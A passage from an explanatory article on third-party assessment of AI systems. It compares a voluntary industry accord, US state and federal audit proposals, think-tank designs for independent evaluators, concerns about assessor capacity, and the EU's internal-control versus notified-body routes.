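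The accord could still have some effect. All six companies have now publicly promised to hire an auditor, and journalists can ask in January who it is. A board committee that receives a critical report will also find it harder to claim ignorance. But the accord itself sets no penalty for missing a deadline, so a company that misses one damages only its reputation.

### American proposals for outside assessment

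Many American lawmakers want more than this. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, surveys state and federal legislation, executive action and industry proposals. The center's companion post, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), distinguishes several designs. The right-hand column adds a likely difficulty for each.

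| Design | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|
| Independent audits of particular uses, such as hiring | Users may decide that the rule doesn't cover them |
| Private "independent verification organisations" that certify models against set claims or requirements | Developers can look for the most lenient one |
| One independent or semi-independent body that does the testing | Its mistakes and delays affect everyone |
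| A government body that approves systems before release | It needs scarce experts and may hold up useful products |
| Outside assessors based within AI companies | They may grow close to the people they assess |

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on developers' own declarations. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. They risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements. SB 813, a bill from the same year, would have let private bodies certify models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California now wants mandatory audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls.

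Proposals in Congress have varied just as much. In 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require advanced models to be tested by the Department of Energy before release. The VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would instead have NIST write voluntary guidelines for assessors. Including the June order and the accord, federal plans range from a promise without penalties to something close to a licence.

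The Center for Democracy and Technology favours outside assessment in principle, because it could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise. But it thinks a badly designed system could overlook the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, if certified developers have legal protection and a lenient certifier approves a model that then injures someone, the victim could find it harder to win compensation.

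To work well, assessors need tests that measure what they are meant to measure, which the Center for Democracy and Technology calls notoriously difficult to construct. They also need a reasonable idea of how people will use or misuse a system, and some agreement about which risks matter. The law also has to cover enough systems. The Center cites New York's law as apparently too narrow to change much of what employers do.

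None of these conditions determines who pays for the assessment. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. It proposes a central clearinghouse for accreditation and funding, so that assessors would depend less on the developers they examine.

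### Are outsiders ready?

The best argument against compulsory outside checks is that too few people can do them well. *Going pro* (2025), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, finds that the field is fragmented and most of its work is ad hoc. If a law suddenly required 1,000 assessments, many would probably be superficial, and buyers might trust them because the law required them. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has chosen to build up the profession first.

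Waiting also slows the growth of expertise, because assessors learn by assessing and few firms will train staff for work that nobody has to buy. interface, a European think tank, therefore wants the AI Office and member states to fund an assessment market for general-purpose AI through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding government testing. Public money could build some capacity before any law creates demand for assessments.

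The immaturity of audit methods is also a weaker reason to accept self-assessment for some tests than for others. There is no agreed way to measure whether a company's AI governance is adequate, but comparing shortlisting rates for men and women takes simple arithmetic, and a second team can repeat it. The EU could have required an outsider for that test and left the rest of the hiring vendor's assessment to internal control. This would have added some cost and delay, but much less than a full examination by a notified body.

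The Commission can later require all or part of the notified-body route for some or all of the other seven areas, after considering how well internal control works and how many assessments notified bodies can handle. It will need evidence from inspections to judge how well internal control works. If national authorities wait for complaints instead, as New York's agency mostly did, internal control will seem to work well even if vendors' declarations are false.
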